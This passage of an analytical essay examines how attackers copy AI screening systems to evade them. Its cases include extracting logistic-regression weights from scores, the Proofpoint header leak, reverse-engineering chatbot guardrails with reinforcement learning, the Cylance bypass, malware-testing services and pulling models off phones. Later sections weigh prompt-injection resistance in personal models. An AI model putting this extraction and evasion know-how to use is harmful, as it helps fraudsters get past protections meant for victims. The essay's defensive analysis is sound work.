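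Even fidelity can mislead if it is measured on the wrong inputs. If the gatekeeper misses one fraudulent email in 1,000 and an attacker's surrogate blocks all 1,000, the two agree on 999 emails. The surrogate's fidelity on fraud is then 99.9%, but it is useless to the attacker because no draft ever passes it. If the surrogate instead passes ten of the emails, including the one the gatekeeper misses, fidelity falls to 99.1%. Yet one in ten of the emails that pass the surrogate now also passes the gatekeeper, which is 100 times the success rate of sending scams blind. Jagielski and colleagues similarly say that an attacker looking for inputs that fool a model would care about altered inputs, and perhaps most about mistakes, rather than everyday data.

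The best-known accusations of copying concern a model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues mention continuing allegations that some AI developers trained their own models on the answers of commercial ones, a practice often called *distillation*, and reached similar performance at much lower cost. The developers' critics and defenders still dispute specific claims. If true, the allegations show that a well-funded company can collect answers on a very large scale from a service that sells them. They are weaker evidence about copying gatekeepers, because a company that wants a capable model has no reason to reproduce the original's mistakes about fake invoices.

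### What early copies cost

The first widely noticed attacks on commercial services came when cloud companies began letting customers train a model and sell predictions from it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that these services typically returned a precise confidence value with every prediction. An attacker can use these values to calculate the contents of a simple model directly.

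Suppose a gatekeeper uses *logistic regression*, which adds up weights as naive Bayes does and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Let x₁ be 1 if the supplier is new and x₂ be 1 if the bank account is abroad, and let each be 0 otherwise. An attacker sends three invoices. One has neither feature and scores 0.05, one has only the new supplier and scores 0.27, and one has only the foreign account and scores 0.50. Taking log [score / (1 − score)] for each invoice turns the formula into linear equations, which give b ≈ −2.94, w₁ ≈ 1.95 and w₂ ≈ 2.94. The attacker can now work out that an invoice with both features would score about 0.88, without sending it. In general, copying a model with d features takes about d + 1 queries.

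If the same gatekeeper returned only "pass" or "block", with a threshold of 0.8, all three invoices would pass and the attacker would learn very little about the weights. He would have to keep changing invoices until he found where the decision switched, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims' models.

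| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each copy matched its target on every input tested. BigML's prices at the time ranged from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, so the largest attack would have cost at most about $20. When Tramèr and colleagues then removed the confidence values and used only the models' decisions, they could still copy several kinds of model with over 99% agreement, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

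Researchers next attacked neural networks, which can represent much more complicated rules. Jagielski and colleagues list a 2017 attack in which Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network using only the target's decisions, choosing new questions as they went. They wanted to find inputs that the target would misclassify, which is also why an attacker would want a copy of a gatekeeper.

Jagielski and colleagues also pointed out that no amount of questioning can recover a typical network's exact numbers, because different sets of numbers can produce identical behaviour. For instance, doubling everything that goes into a certain kind of artificial neuron and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. At most, a questioner can obtain a network that gives the same answer as the original to every input.

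Copying a model by questioning it can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy, where p is the number of values each input can have and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 possible values and k = 4, pᵏ is over four billion. These networks return zero except in one tiny region, which the questioner can discover only by happening to query it. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the usual training methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to imitate deep networks with random weights.

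These are worst cases, and real gatekeepers aren't random networks. But the results suggest why a surrogate can agree with its target on ordinary mail and still miss a rare exception, such as a narrow kind of invoice that the gatekeeper always passes. That exception would be very useful to an attacker, but he needs only one mistake and can look for one that is easier to find.

Jagielski and colleagues developed a training method that reached high accuracy with one-sixteenth as many queries as earlier extraction methods. They also reproduced a two-layer network's behaviour exactly by calculating its weights from very precise outputs. Neither result transfers directly to a modern language model. Zhao and colleagues describe recovering every weight in a model with billions of them as impractical, so attackers who want to imitate such a model generally have to train a surrogate.

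### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, researchers copied part of a commercial email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. This is the published case closest to the bookkeeper's situation, because the researchers attacked a working mail filter from the outside.

AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers built a "copy-cat" model of the filter made by Proofpoint, an email-security company, and studied it to learn how to write malicious emails that would score well. They then got such emails past the live system. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, and published their code under the name Proof Pudding. In March 2020, the US standards agency NIST listed the weakness as CVE-2019-20634 in the catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws.

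Proofpoint's filter wrote some of its scores into email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message and that mail programs normally hide. The scores were there mainly so that customers could see how each message had scored. The researchers collected these headers and trained a model to predict the score from the email. In the extraction formula, x was the email and y was the score in its header.

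Those scores were meant for customers, but senders could see them too. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that an email to a nonexistent address could pass through the filter, reach another company's mail server behind it, and bounce back with the headers attached. The sender could then learn the email's score, when they should have learned at most whether it got through.

Proofpoint replied that the researchers had copied one part of a larger system. The copied engine, called MLX, detected spam but not viruses or other malware, and the score in question was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block mail. The company said the vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a model trained on old scores would not reproduce it. It also updated its spam rules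 every five minutes. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or "low". It advised customers to reject mail for unknown recipients before processing it further, and said they could remove the score headers without making the filter less effective.

The reply gives good reasons to think the copy was less useful against a typical customer than the word "copy-cat" suggests. A scam email that got past MLX would still have had to get past the newer engine, which might have scored it quite differently for the bookkeeper than for her colleague. But Proofpoint did not deny that outsiders could build the copy, and it listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected. Updating rules every five minutes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a filter can receive hundreds of new rules a day and still treat most words as it did before.

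Neither AVID nor Proofpoint says how many scores the researchers collected, how closely their model matched MLX, or what share of their emails got through. The case therefore establishes that outsiders can copy a component of a real filter and benefit from it, but not how likely they are to succeed. It also shows that the designer of a gatekeeper doesn't fully control what attackers can see, since the leak depended on Proofpoint's headers, a customer's settings and the behaviour of a mail server that Proofpoint hadn't made.

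### Imitating a chatbot's safety filter

Today's screening systems are much harder to describe than a list of word weights, but attackers can now start with a free language model that can already process English and recognize fraud. They only have to train it to match what the target accepts and blocks.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the *guardrails* of three commercial chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3). A guardrail is the part of the system that stops it from giving harmful answers. They couldn't question the guardrails separately, so they worked from the chatbots' final responses. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the surrogate. They used one collection of jailbreak attempts (3,600 prompts for training and 400 for testing) and one of prompt injections (4,200 for training and 800 for testing).

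The surrogate answered a prompt, and the researchers asked the target chatbot to rate the answer for safety and quality. They used the rating as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, training that makes highly rated behaviour more common. They then looked for the prompts on which the surrogate and the target differed most, and generated more like them for the next round. Yao and colleagues report that the whole process cost less than $85 in fees and took up to 600 training steps, but they don't give the total number of queries.

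Their main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It is not the share of prompts on which the copy and the original made the same decision. Two systems could agree on almost every question about ethics and still disagree about which fake invoices to block.

Yao and colleagues also compared how harmful each chatbot's and its surrogate's responses were. The results below are scores from Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, and lower scores mean safer responses.

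| Target | Jailbreaks: target | Jailbreaks: surrogate | Injections: target | Injections: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

The surrogates matched the originals fairly closely on injections but were far more permissive on jailbreaks, where ChatGPT's surrogate scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. They still did better than copies made with two older extraction methods. A different judge, GPT-4o, rated the surrogates' responses to injections as slightly safer than the originals'. The measured similarity therefore depends on the judge, and even equal average scores would not mean that the two systems fail on the same prompts.

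A further test measured how well the surrogates told harmful prompts from harmless ones. The surrogate trained on ChatGPT caught 85% of the harmful prompts in the jailbreak test, and its other results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Across all targets and both collections, the surrogates missed between 15% and 26.5% of harmful prompts. These figures are respectable for a filter that takes little compute, but they measure how accurately the surrogates classify prompts, not how closely they match their targets. For example, if a surrogate misses 15% of a set of harmful prompts and its target misses 3%, the target will catch four out of five of the prompts that get past the surrogate, even if the surrogate misses every prompt that the target misses.

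The study is still important because it shows that an outsider can build a filter roughly similar to a commercial one for the price of a restaurant meal for two. In the earlier example, a surrogate that produced many false leads still improved the attacker's odds a hundredfold. But the study doesn't report how often the surrogates and their targets made the same decision about the same prompt, which is the number the bookkeeper would want to know.

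The method also relied on a chatbot grading text when a customer asks. A gatekeeper has no reason to offer that service, and the bookkeeper's gatekeeper doesn't send strangers grades for their emails.

Other researchers have worked from the target model itself instead of questioning it. A language model that refuses harmful requests must somehow separate them from harmless ones, and these researchers tried to isolate that decision in a smaller classifier. They built one version from only half of Llama 2, an open model. The work is good evidence that a surrogate can leave out much of a large model and still capture its refusals. However, the method requires the model's file, so it provides little evidence about what an attacker could learn from answers alone.

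### Six methods under the same conditions

Claims about extraction are hard to compare because studies use different targets, questions and measures of success. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of six extraction methods run under matching conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker saw only the text of the target's answers and could ask 1,000 questions. Most questions came from a pool in which 80% were requests that real people had made to chatbots, and the rest came from public tests of mathematics, science and common sense.

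Liu and colleagues measured each surrogate's abilities by its average accuracy on six public tests. They measured its fidelity by giving the surrogate and the target 3,000 new open-ended prompts and comparing their answers with BERTScore, which uses another language model to estimate how similar two texts are. They rescaled the score so that identical texts get 1 and typical unrelated texts get about 0.

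| Method | What the surrogate learns from | Average accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | The target's answers, preferred over the surrogate's own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, with the rest removed | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons between the target's answers and its own | 57.4% | 0.289 |
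| GAD | A second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching's surrogate did as well on the ability tests as any other surrogate, but its answers to open-ended prompts hardly resembled the target's. This is as one would expect, because it was trained only on bare answers, such as the letter of the right option, and not on the target's explanations. The two most elaborate methods, LoRD and GAD, did worse on average than simply training on the answers.

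Liu and colleagues then repeated four of the methods with 100 and 10,000 questions.

| Method | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 61.1% / 60.5% | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% / 61.1% / 61.4% | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 61.1% / 56.3% | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 59.1% / 57.7% | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

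Asking a hundred times as many questions raised SODA's accuracy by about half a percentage point but lowered the accuracy of the other three methods. Fidelity stayed level for QEDKS and fell for the other three, including SODA.

A larger query budget may still help attackers. At 10,000 questions, over 40% of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD and SODA surrogates' output were repeats, compared with about 12% at 100 questions. That looks like training gone wrong. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept many of the training settings fixed instead of tuning them for each budget, which is fair for a comparison, but a real attacker would notice the repetition and try again.

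The surrogate's 61% accuracy on the benchmark also doesn't show how much it learned from the target, because Liu and colleagues give no score for the surrogate before extraction. It probably had most of that ability already, since 100 questions produced nearly the same accuracy as 1,000. Meta had trained the small Llama model to answer such questions before anyone used it as a surrogate.

The choice of models mattered as well. For their tests of defences, Liu and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the target and a small Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions as the surrogate. Before they added any defence, three of the methods got fidelity scores between −0.02 and 0.14 on this pair. An attacker who starts with a model from the target's family that already behaves much like it may look like a skilled copier when much of the resemblance was there from the beginning.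 (The defences themselves worked against some methods and not others.)

In one respect, the benchmark measures something harder than copying a gatekeeper's decisions. Two chatbots can give the same advice in different words and get a low similarity score, while a gatekeeper has only three possible answers. A fidelity score of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that a surrogate would agree with a gatekeeper 35% of the time, and the benchmark can't be used to show that gatekeepers are hard to copy. But it weakens the assumption, made in many warnings about cheap extraction, that a copy about as capable as the original also behaves the same way.

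Tramèr and colleagues showed that a simple model is easy to copy when it reports precise scores to anyone who pays for them. Yao and colleagues' evidence suggests that a modern filter can also be trained cheaply to classify harmful requests in broadly the same way as its target. Neither the $85 study nor the October benchmark measured whether such a filter would predict how a particular gatekeeper judges a particular fake invoice.

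Strangers can't ask the bookkeeper's gatekeeper thousands of questions and read the answers, an important protection that a commercial chatbot lacks. It lasts only as long as the answers stay private. Proofpoint's customers probably thought their answers were private when they were not.

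## Copies that are bought, installed or downloaded

A fraudster who wants to practise against the bookkeeper's gatekeeper may not need to train a surrogate. If the gatekeeper is a commercial product, he can subscribe to it. If its model runs on a phone, he can buy the same phone. If the developer started from a publicly available model, he can download that model.

None of these copies comes with the bookkeeper's private information, so the fraudster's copy can predict only the part of her gatekeeper's judgement that is the same for every customer. Her gatekeeper may have a record of the suppliers she has paid, the rules she has written and the warnings she has dismissed, while his copy starts with none of this. An invoice that passes on his account may fail on hers because she has never dealt with the supplier. Another may fail on his but pass on hers because she has told her gatekeeper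 to be less strict with invoices under a certain amount.

### What each copy includes

A subscription gives the fraudster the same model, software for preparing emails and updates as the bookkeeper. He can send fake invoices to his own account and see which ones arrive, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with his test account. Unlike a surrogate, a subscription stays up to date when the provider changes the model. However, he never sees the model's weights. If the product runs on the provider's computers, the provider can also see everything he submits, and an account whose only mail is 5,000 versions of one invoice would be unusual.

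An attacker who owns the device can work on it unobserved. *SoK*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), considers attacks on the model file practical because developers ship the file to every user, and an attacker can study it on his own phone. It is more doubtful about attacks that require control of the model's input, because the phone's owner usually chooses that input, for example by deciding what to photograph. Message screening is an exception, because strangers write the messages.

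In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied Android's filter for sensitive images from a phone and then fooled it. A copy from a phone is incomplete, however, if the product also relies on data on the company's servers, such as a sender's reputation.

Downloading a model takes even less effort. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on secure hardware for phones, lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the small language models that companies have released publicly, and notes that developers increasingly build such models into their apps. The fraudster can legally get all of the original model's weights, but not what the developer added, which may include further training, written instructions and the thresholds for blocking. He also has to find out or guess which model the developer used.

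The public original can still be useful to an attacker. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack on 53 Android apps whose developers had further trained public models for their own purposes. Using models built from the same public originals, the attackers succeeded against 38 of the apps. This figure doesn't show what share of the attack inputs carried over from the attackers' models to the apps' models. Most research on phone models concerns images, and Huang and colleagues say the security of language models on phones remains unexplored.

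### The Cylance case

Antivirus software provides the longest record of what happens when attackers can buy the gatekeeper. It screens files much as the bookkeeper's gatekeeper screens invoices, and malware authors can install it like anyone else.

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance PROTECT, a BlackBerry product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. According to Packt Hub, the researchers chose it because it was a leading product and publicly available. They studied the product and found that its model relied too heavily on certain details as signs of a harmless file. They could exploit this bias to get known malware through without rewriting the malware.

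Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that the bypass worked with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, gives the reported success rate as about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It adds that Cylance's own tests found a rate of 50%, and it judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

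Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned the company before publishing. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it worked on one component in certain circumstances. Within three days, the company had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it planned to fix the software on customers' computers over the next few days.

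Cylance's repair added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against files in which a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought that the features still in use "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and that Skylight's approach would probably work on other companies' products. It advised customers to keep other kinds of detection alongside machine learning.

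According to the centre, the bias came from some unusual design choices Cylance had made so that the product would recognise files it should allow. A gatekeeper's designer faces the same temptation, but any rule that reliably keeps real invoices from being blocked also describes what a fake one should look like.

The bookkeeper is somewhat better protected than Cylance's customers were, because whether an invoice is fraudulent depends a great deal on whether the recipient ordered anything. A copy without the customer's private information was good enough for Skylight because whether a file is malicious depends little on who receives it.

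### Private testing as a business

Most malware authors could pay someone to run their files through many scanners and report which ones flagged them, so they never needed to understand a scanner the way Skylight did.

Legitimate services do this too, but they tell users that they share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so a criminal who tested new malware there would expose it to those companies. Scan4you, which operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users, let people upload files anonymously and promised not to share information about the files (U.S. Department of Justice, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*).

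One Scan4you customer tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from shops across the United States. The intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. He built Scan4you into his malware toolkit so users could check a file without visiting the website.

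Dark Reading's *'Scan4you' Operator Gets 14-Year Sentence* (2018) reports that the operator, Ruslans Bondars, was sentenced in September of that year. The court found a loss of $20.5 billion. That figure measures the damage from the malware but can't show how much of it depended on private testing, since some of the attacks might have worked without it.

The trade continued after the conviction. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists them as AVCheck.net, Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind in the world and says that such services abuse legal antivirus software. The criminals were evidently testing their malware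 against the same products that protected their victims.

The related sites sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that scanners don't recognise it, so a customer could buy both the disguise and a way to test it from connected services. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for. Court documents also allege links between the services and known ransomware groups. The Dutch police put up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users.

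These cases show that criminals will pay for private testing and that one technically skilled operator can supply thousands of others. But the official statements are about malware and don't mention a similar service for testing scam messages against AI gatekeepers. Such a service would also be less useful than the malware services, because its test accounts would lack each victim's private information.

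### How well phones protect their models

Attackers who want the model itself, not just its verdicts, have often found it in the app's files. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the first large measurement of this problem, examined 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 602 of which (41%) stored the models without encryption. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with such models encrypted them.

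Sun and colleagues then tested whether encryption helped. They chose apps with encrypted models and tried to run the features that used them on their own phones. This often failed, for example because a banking app required a local account. They got 29 models to run and recovered 18 of them in readable form, using methods they described as unsophisticated. Because developers often buy models from the same suppliers, the recovered models affected 347 apps. They had favoured popular models when choosing what to test, so 18 out of 29 is not an estimate for all encrypted apps.

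They contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. One hadn't known that its model could leak, another hadn't realised what a leak could lead to, and two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks.

By late 2026, the evidence included filters built into the phone's own operating system. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's publicly distributed system software, an iPhone X and a virtual test device. They could read the learned numbers in 368 of them. The collection ranges from battery management to message filtering and counts the same model again for each platform, so this share can't be compared directly with the 41% for Android apps.

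The text-message filter matters most here. Its Indian-English version was byte-for-byte identical in the iPhone and iPad software and on the test device. Of six filter files on the iPhone X, which ran the much older iOS 16.7, four were identical to files in iOS 26.1. A copy of this filter would therefore have stayed accurate through several years of updates. The filters took 13 to 52 milliseconds to classify a message on the test device. At that speed, an attacker could try the 5,000 drafts from the earlier example in 1 to 4.5 minutes.

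Small changes to the text altered 13 of 20 verdicts by the Indian-English filter and 14 of 20 by the US-English one. Agyemang and colleagues hadn't identified the component of the US filter that turns text into numbers and used a substitute, so their copy may have judged some messages differently from a real iPhone even though it had the right weights. The filters also labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered phishing messages "transactional", the category for things like receipts. Ten messages is a tiny sample, and the researchers didn't check where the phone would have put messages with that label.

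They reported three other findings to Apple, a crash and two leaks of internal information. Apple declined all three, saying they didn't cross a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable weights or the phishing results, so Apple's reply doesn't cover them.

Copying models is also harder in practice than the number of published attacks suggests. Another survey, *SoK* by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, lists 25 attacks for extracting models from devices, of which the team could reproduce only eight. Of the other 17, 15 had no public code and two had code that didn't reproduce the attack. But the simplest attacks, which take a model out of an app, worked in all three cases where the code was available.

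### Keeping the model on the phone or on a server

If the gatekeeper runs on the bookkeeper's phone, the developer can promise her that her mail never leaves the phone. The gatekeeper also responds quickly and works without a connection. But every customer, including any fraudsters, receives a copy of the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

If the model runs on a server instead, the fraudster has to send his drafts to the company, which can count them, refuse them or close his account. The company can also repair a weakness for everyone at once, as BlackBerry did with its server-based scoring before customers' computers received an update. But the bookkeeper's mail then passes through the company's computers, and anyone with a subscription can still query the model. Proofpoint's filter, for example, was copied using the scores it gave out, without access to the file.

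There is a strong case for running a gatekeeper on the phone if it reads private messages, and developers have tended to agree. Sun and colleagues found that apps used models on the phone for security tasks such as checking faces, while none of the server-based models they examined had security-critical uses. The practical question is how much of a model a phone can hide from its owner.

The easiest defense is to encrypt the stored model, which stops people from copying a readable version out of an app's files. Nayan and colleagues consider even ordinary encryption highly effective against large-scale copying. But the phone has to decrypt the model to use it, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers can then take the readable version from the phone's memory.

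Secure hardware closes that gap by running the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the device that even the operating system can't read. This matters because the operating system is a large target. According to *FlexServe*, the Linux kernel, which Android uses, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. The same isolation protects the user's messages while the model processes them.

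In 2020, Sun and colleagues thought it impractical to run whole models this way, because secure hardware couldn't make efficient use of the graphics chips that speed them up. Newer designs have largely answered that objection. Huang and colleagues collected measurements of several kinds of protection:

| Protection | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the weights (DynaMO) | Share of weights extracted fell from 98.8% to 52.5% | 28.1% more memory |
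| Tying the model to one app (MMGuard) | Copied models stopped working properly; the tool could protect 37 of 43 apps | About 0.45 seconds longer to start |
| Running a language model in secure hardware (*TZ-LLM*) | Weights hidden from the operating system | First word 5.2–28.3% later, then 1.3–4.9% slower |

The obstacle now is adoption. Huang and colleagues say that phones still lack a widely used system that lets developers run different models in secure hardware without much extra work. Many designs save time by keeping only part of the model in the secure hardware, and attackers have recovered hidden weights from some of these by using the public model the developer had built on. Open weights can therefore help attackers defeat the hardware's protection, as well as make breaking it unnecessary.

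With *remote attestation*, the secure hardware sends the developer a signed report of the software it is running, and the developer releases the model only if the report is correct. One design in Huang and colleagues' survey sends the model encrypted after this check and decrypts it only inside the protected area. A developer can use attestation to refuse a phone whose owner has tampered with that software. Attestation does not reveal the owner's intentions, so a fraudster can still pass the check by buying a genuine phone and leaving that software unmodified.

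An attacker who has a copy can send himself messages and see which ones set off a warning. Nayan and colleagues describe an imaginary attacker who meets encryption, then secure hardware, then scrambled communication between the phone's components, and finally resorts to questioning the model and training a copy on its answers. The hardware still hinders this attacker, who can no longer calculate how each change to a message affects the score. The disadvantage may be small, since Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker did nearly as well without seeing the model's replies.

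Much of the research also focuses on harm to the model's developer rather than its user. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the defences were meant to protect the developer's intellectual property. About a third of the research on attacks concerned inputs designed to fool the model, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

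## Simulating a gatekeeper trained on one person

A bought copy of the gatekeeper lacks what the bookkeeper's own copy has learned from her, so it would be least useful to an attacker if her gatekeeper were trained mostly on her data. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised June 2026) proposes roughly this kind of system, an AI that learns to imitate one user, and argues that this would also make the AI harder to manipulate.

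### The Guardian Angels proposal

Branwen writes that his great-aunt's voicemail was full every time he phoned. She no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams, so her daughter screened everything for her. He expects AI-written deception to put him in the same position within a few years, and he wants software that could do this screening for him, along with much of his other work.

Branwen's "guardian angel" would be a language model trained to imitate one user's personality, values and preferences, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT has one personality for all its users. It would learn to predict what she would write next, starting with her emails, chat logs and other writing, and would keep training as new material arrived. Branwen suggests running several versions side by side and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When unsure, the system would ask the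 user and train on her answer. He hopes the questions would dwindle to a few hard ones a day. He thinks designers should plan for more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices.

Such a gatekeeper would judge the fake invoice by predicting what the bookkeeper would do with it. If its versions disagreed, it would ask her whether she had ordered anything from this supplier, and her answer would affect how it handled similar invoices later.

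Branwen's argument that this would be more secure has five steps:

1. A chatbot has to serve anyone, so almost any instruction could be a legitimate request from somebody. This is what makes prompt injection possible.
2. A model trained on one person serves only that person and has learned what she would plausibly want. Someone with no reason to email her passwords to a Russian address would not ask for it.
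3. The model can therefore treat the text of an email as something to read, much as the bookkeeper does, and has no reason to obey it.
4. If a request is unclear, the model asks her.
5. It then trains on her answer and should not make the same mistake twice. An attack that works on a model with fixed weights can work again and again.

He introduces the conclusion with "I speculate" and rates his confidence in the essay as "possible". He planned a prototype for summer 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, to see whether it could write an essay he would publish and answer readers' questions as he would. Neither test would show whether a stranger could manipulate the prototype.

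The argument is more convincing for prompt injection than for ordinary deception. A bookkeeper has no reason to obey hidden text in an invoice, but she does pay invoices, and a model that imitated her perfectly would approve every fake she would have approved. The great-aunt's daughter is useful because she judges calls differently from her mother. Branwen does say that a guardian angel should produce what its user would produce "but with higher quality". One critic replied that this phrase leaves out nearly all of the difficulty, because nobody knows how to make an imitation of a person wiser without changing its values in unwanted ways.

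### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter agreed that a personal model would ignore a sternly worded instruction to send passwords abroad, but expected other attacks to work just as well. He thought a persona was a thin layer over a model that continues any text in whatever way seems to fit. He expected attackers to exploit the persona itself instead of imitating a boss giving orders, for example with text presented as further information about the model's own character. Another commenter expected false information about the model's role or its earlier thoughts to cause problems.

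Continual training could make this worse, because if the gatekeeper trains on all the mail it reads, strangers write part of its training data. A designer could limit training to the user's own words and answers, but the model would then learn more slowly about the people who write to her.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives the thin-layer objection some support. It compared models' self-reports with their behaviour, with and without an assigned persona. Personas made the self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not generally make behaviour match the reports. A gatekeeper could therefore describe itself convincingly as a cautious bookkeeper and still handle invoices like any other chatbot. Branwen wants to train the persona into the model's weights, which may have a deeper effect than assigning one.

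Another objection was that personal models would fall behind. Ordinary computers can't run the best open models, and those are weaker than the best closed ones, so a personal gatekeeper might face attackers with much better AI. A supporter replied that individuals may not need the most powerful models, that secure cloud services could supply the computing power, and that extra filters could check the model's inputs and outputs. Branwen suggests keeping the user's data in a log, so that the user can train newer models on it as they appear. These replies deal fairly well with the shortage of computing power, but they don't show that a persona resists manipulation. A system that needs extra filters also relies on something other than the persona.

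Another commenter thought the proposal depended on a good measure of the model's confidence, since otherwise the user would have to review everything that mattered. This is a particular problem if the attacker has a surrogate, because he can choose the draft that the surrogate passes with the most confidence. If the surrogate imitates the real gatekeeper well, the gatekeeper probably won't ask the user about it.

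### Personal data as a secret key

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. The bookkeeper's data might serve as that key.

A good key is random, so nobody can guess one part from another, and its owner can replace it after a leak. The bookkeeper's personality is neither random nor replaceable. Most bookkeepers are wary of new suppliers, anyone she has emailed can see how she writes, and she can't change her personality after someone steals her mailbox. Other facts about her are much more like a key.

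| Information | Who else may have it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and professional profiles | Anyone | Years |
| Survey answers and purchase records | The companies that collected them, and anyone who obtains a leak | Years |
| Earlier correspondence | Everyone she has written to, and anyone who breaks into their accounts | Months or years |
| Contacts and payment history | Her bank, and each supplier for its own part | Months |
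| Corrections she has given the gatekeeper | Perhaps the gatekeeper's provider | Until later training overrides them |
| Current plans and outstanding orders | Colleagues and the supplier concerned | Days or weeks |

Branwen would be unusually easy to imitate. His planned training data includes millions of words from his public website and his posts on several forums, all of which an attacker could also use. The attacker would lack his emails, private messages, flashcards and answers to the model's questions.

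Even partial knowledge can help an attacker. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a company's email using messages from Enron, the American energy company. Language models played the employees. Each had a role, an email history and a warning to watch for phishing, so they were a little like personal gatekeepers. Other models sent phishing emails from compromised accounts inside the company.

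Miao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, which is the chance that a recipient finds a random phishing email more suspicious than a random legitimate one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Against a frequent contact, the score was 0.874 when the attacker had no earlier correspondence and 0.734 when it had some. A small amount of correspondence was enough to cause most of the drop. The test involved no people and no gatekeeper trained on a real person, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the result suggests that personal context is a weaker defence once the attacker has part of it.

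### How well models predict individuals

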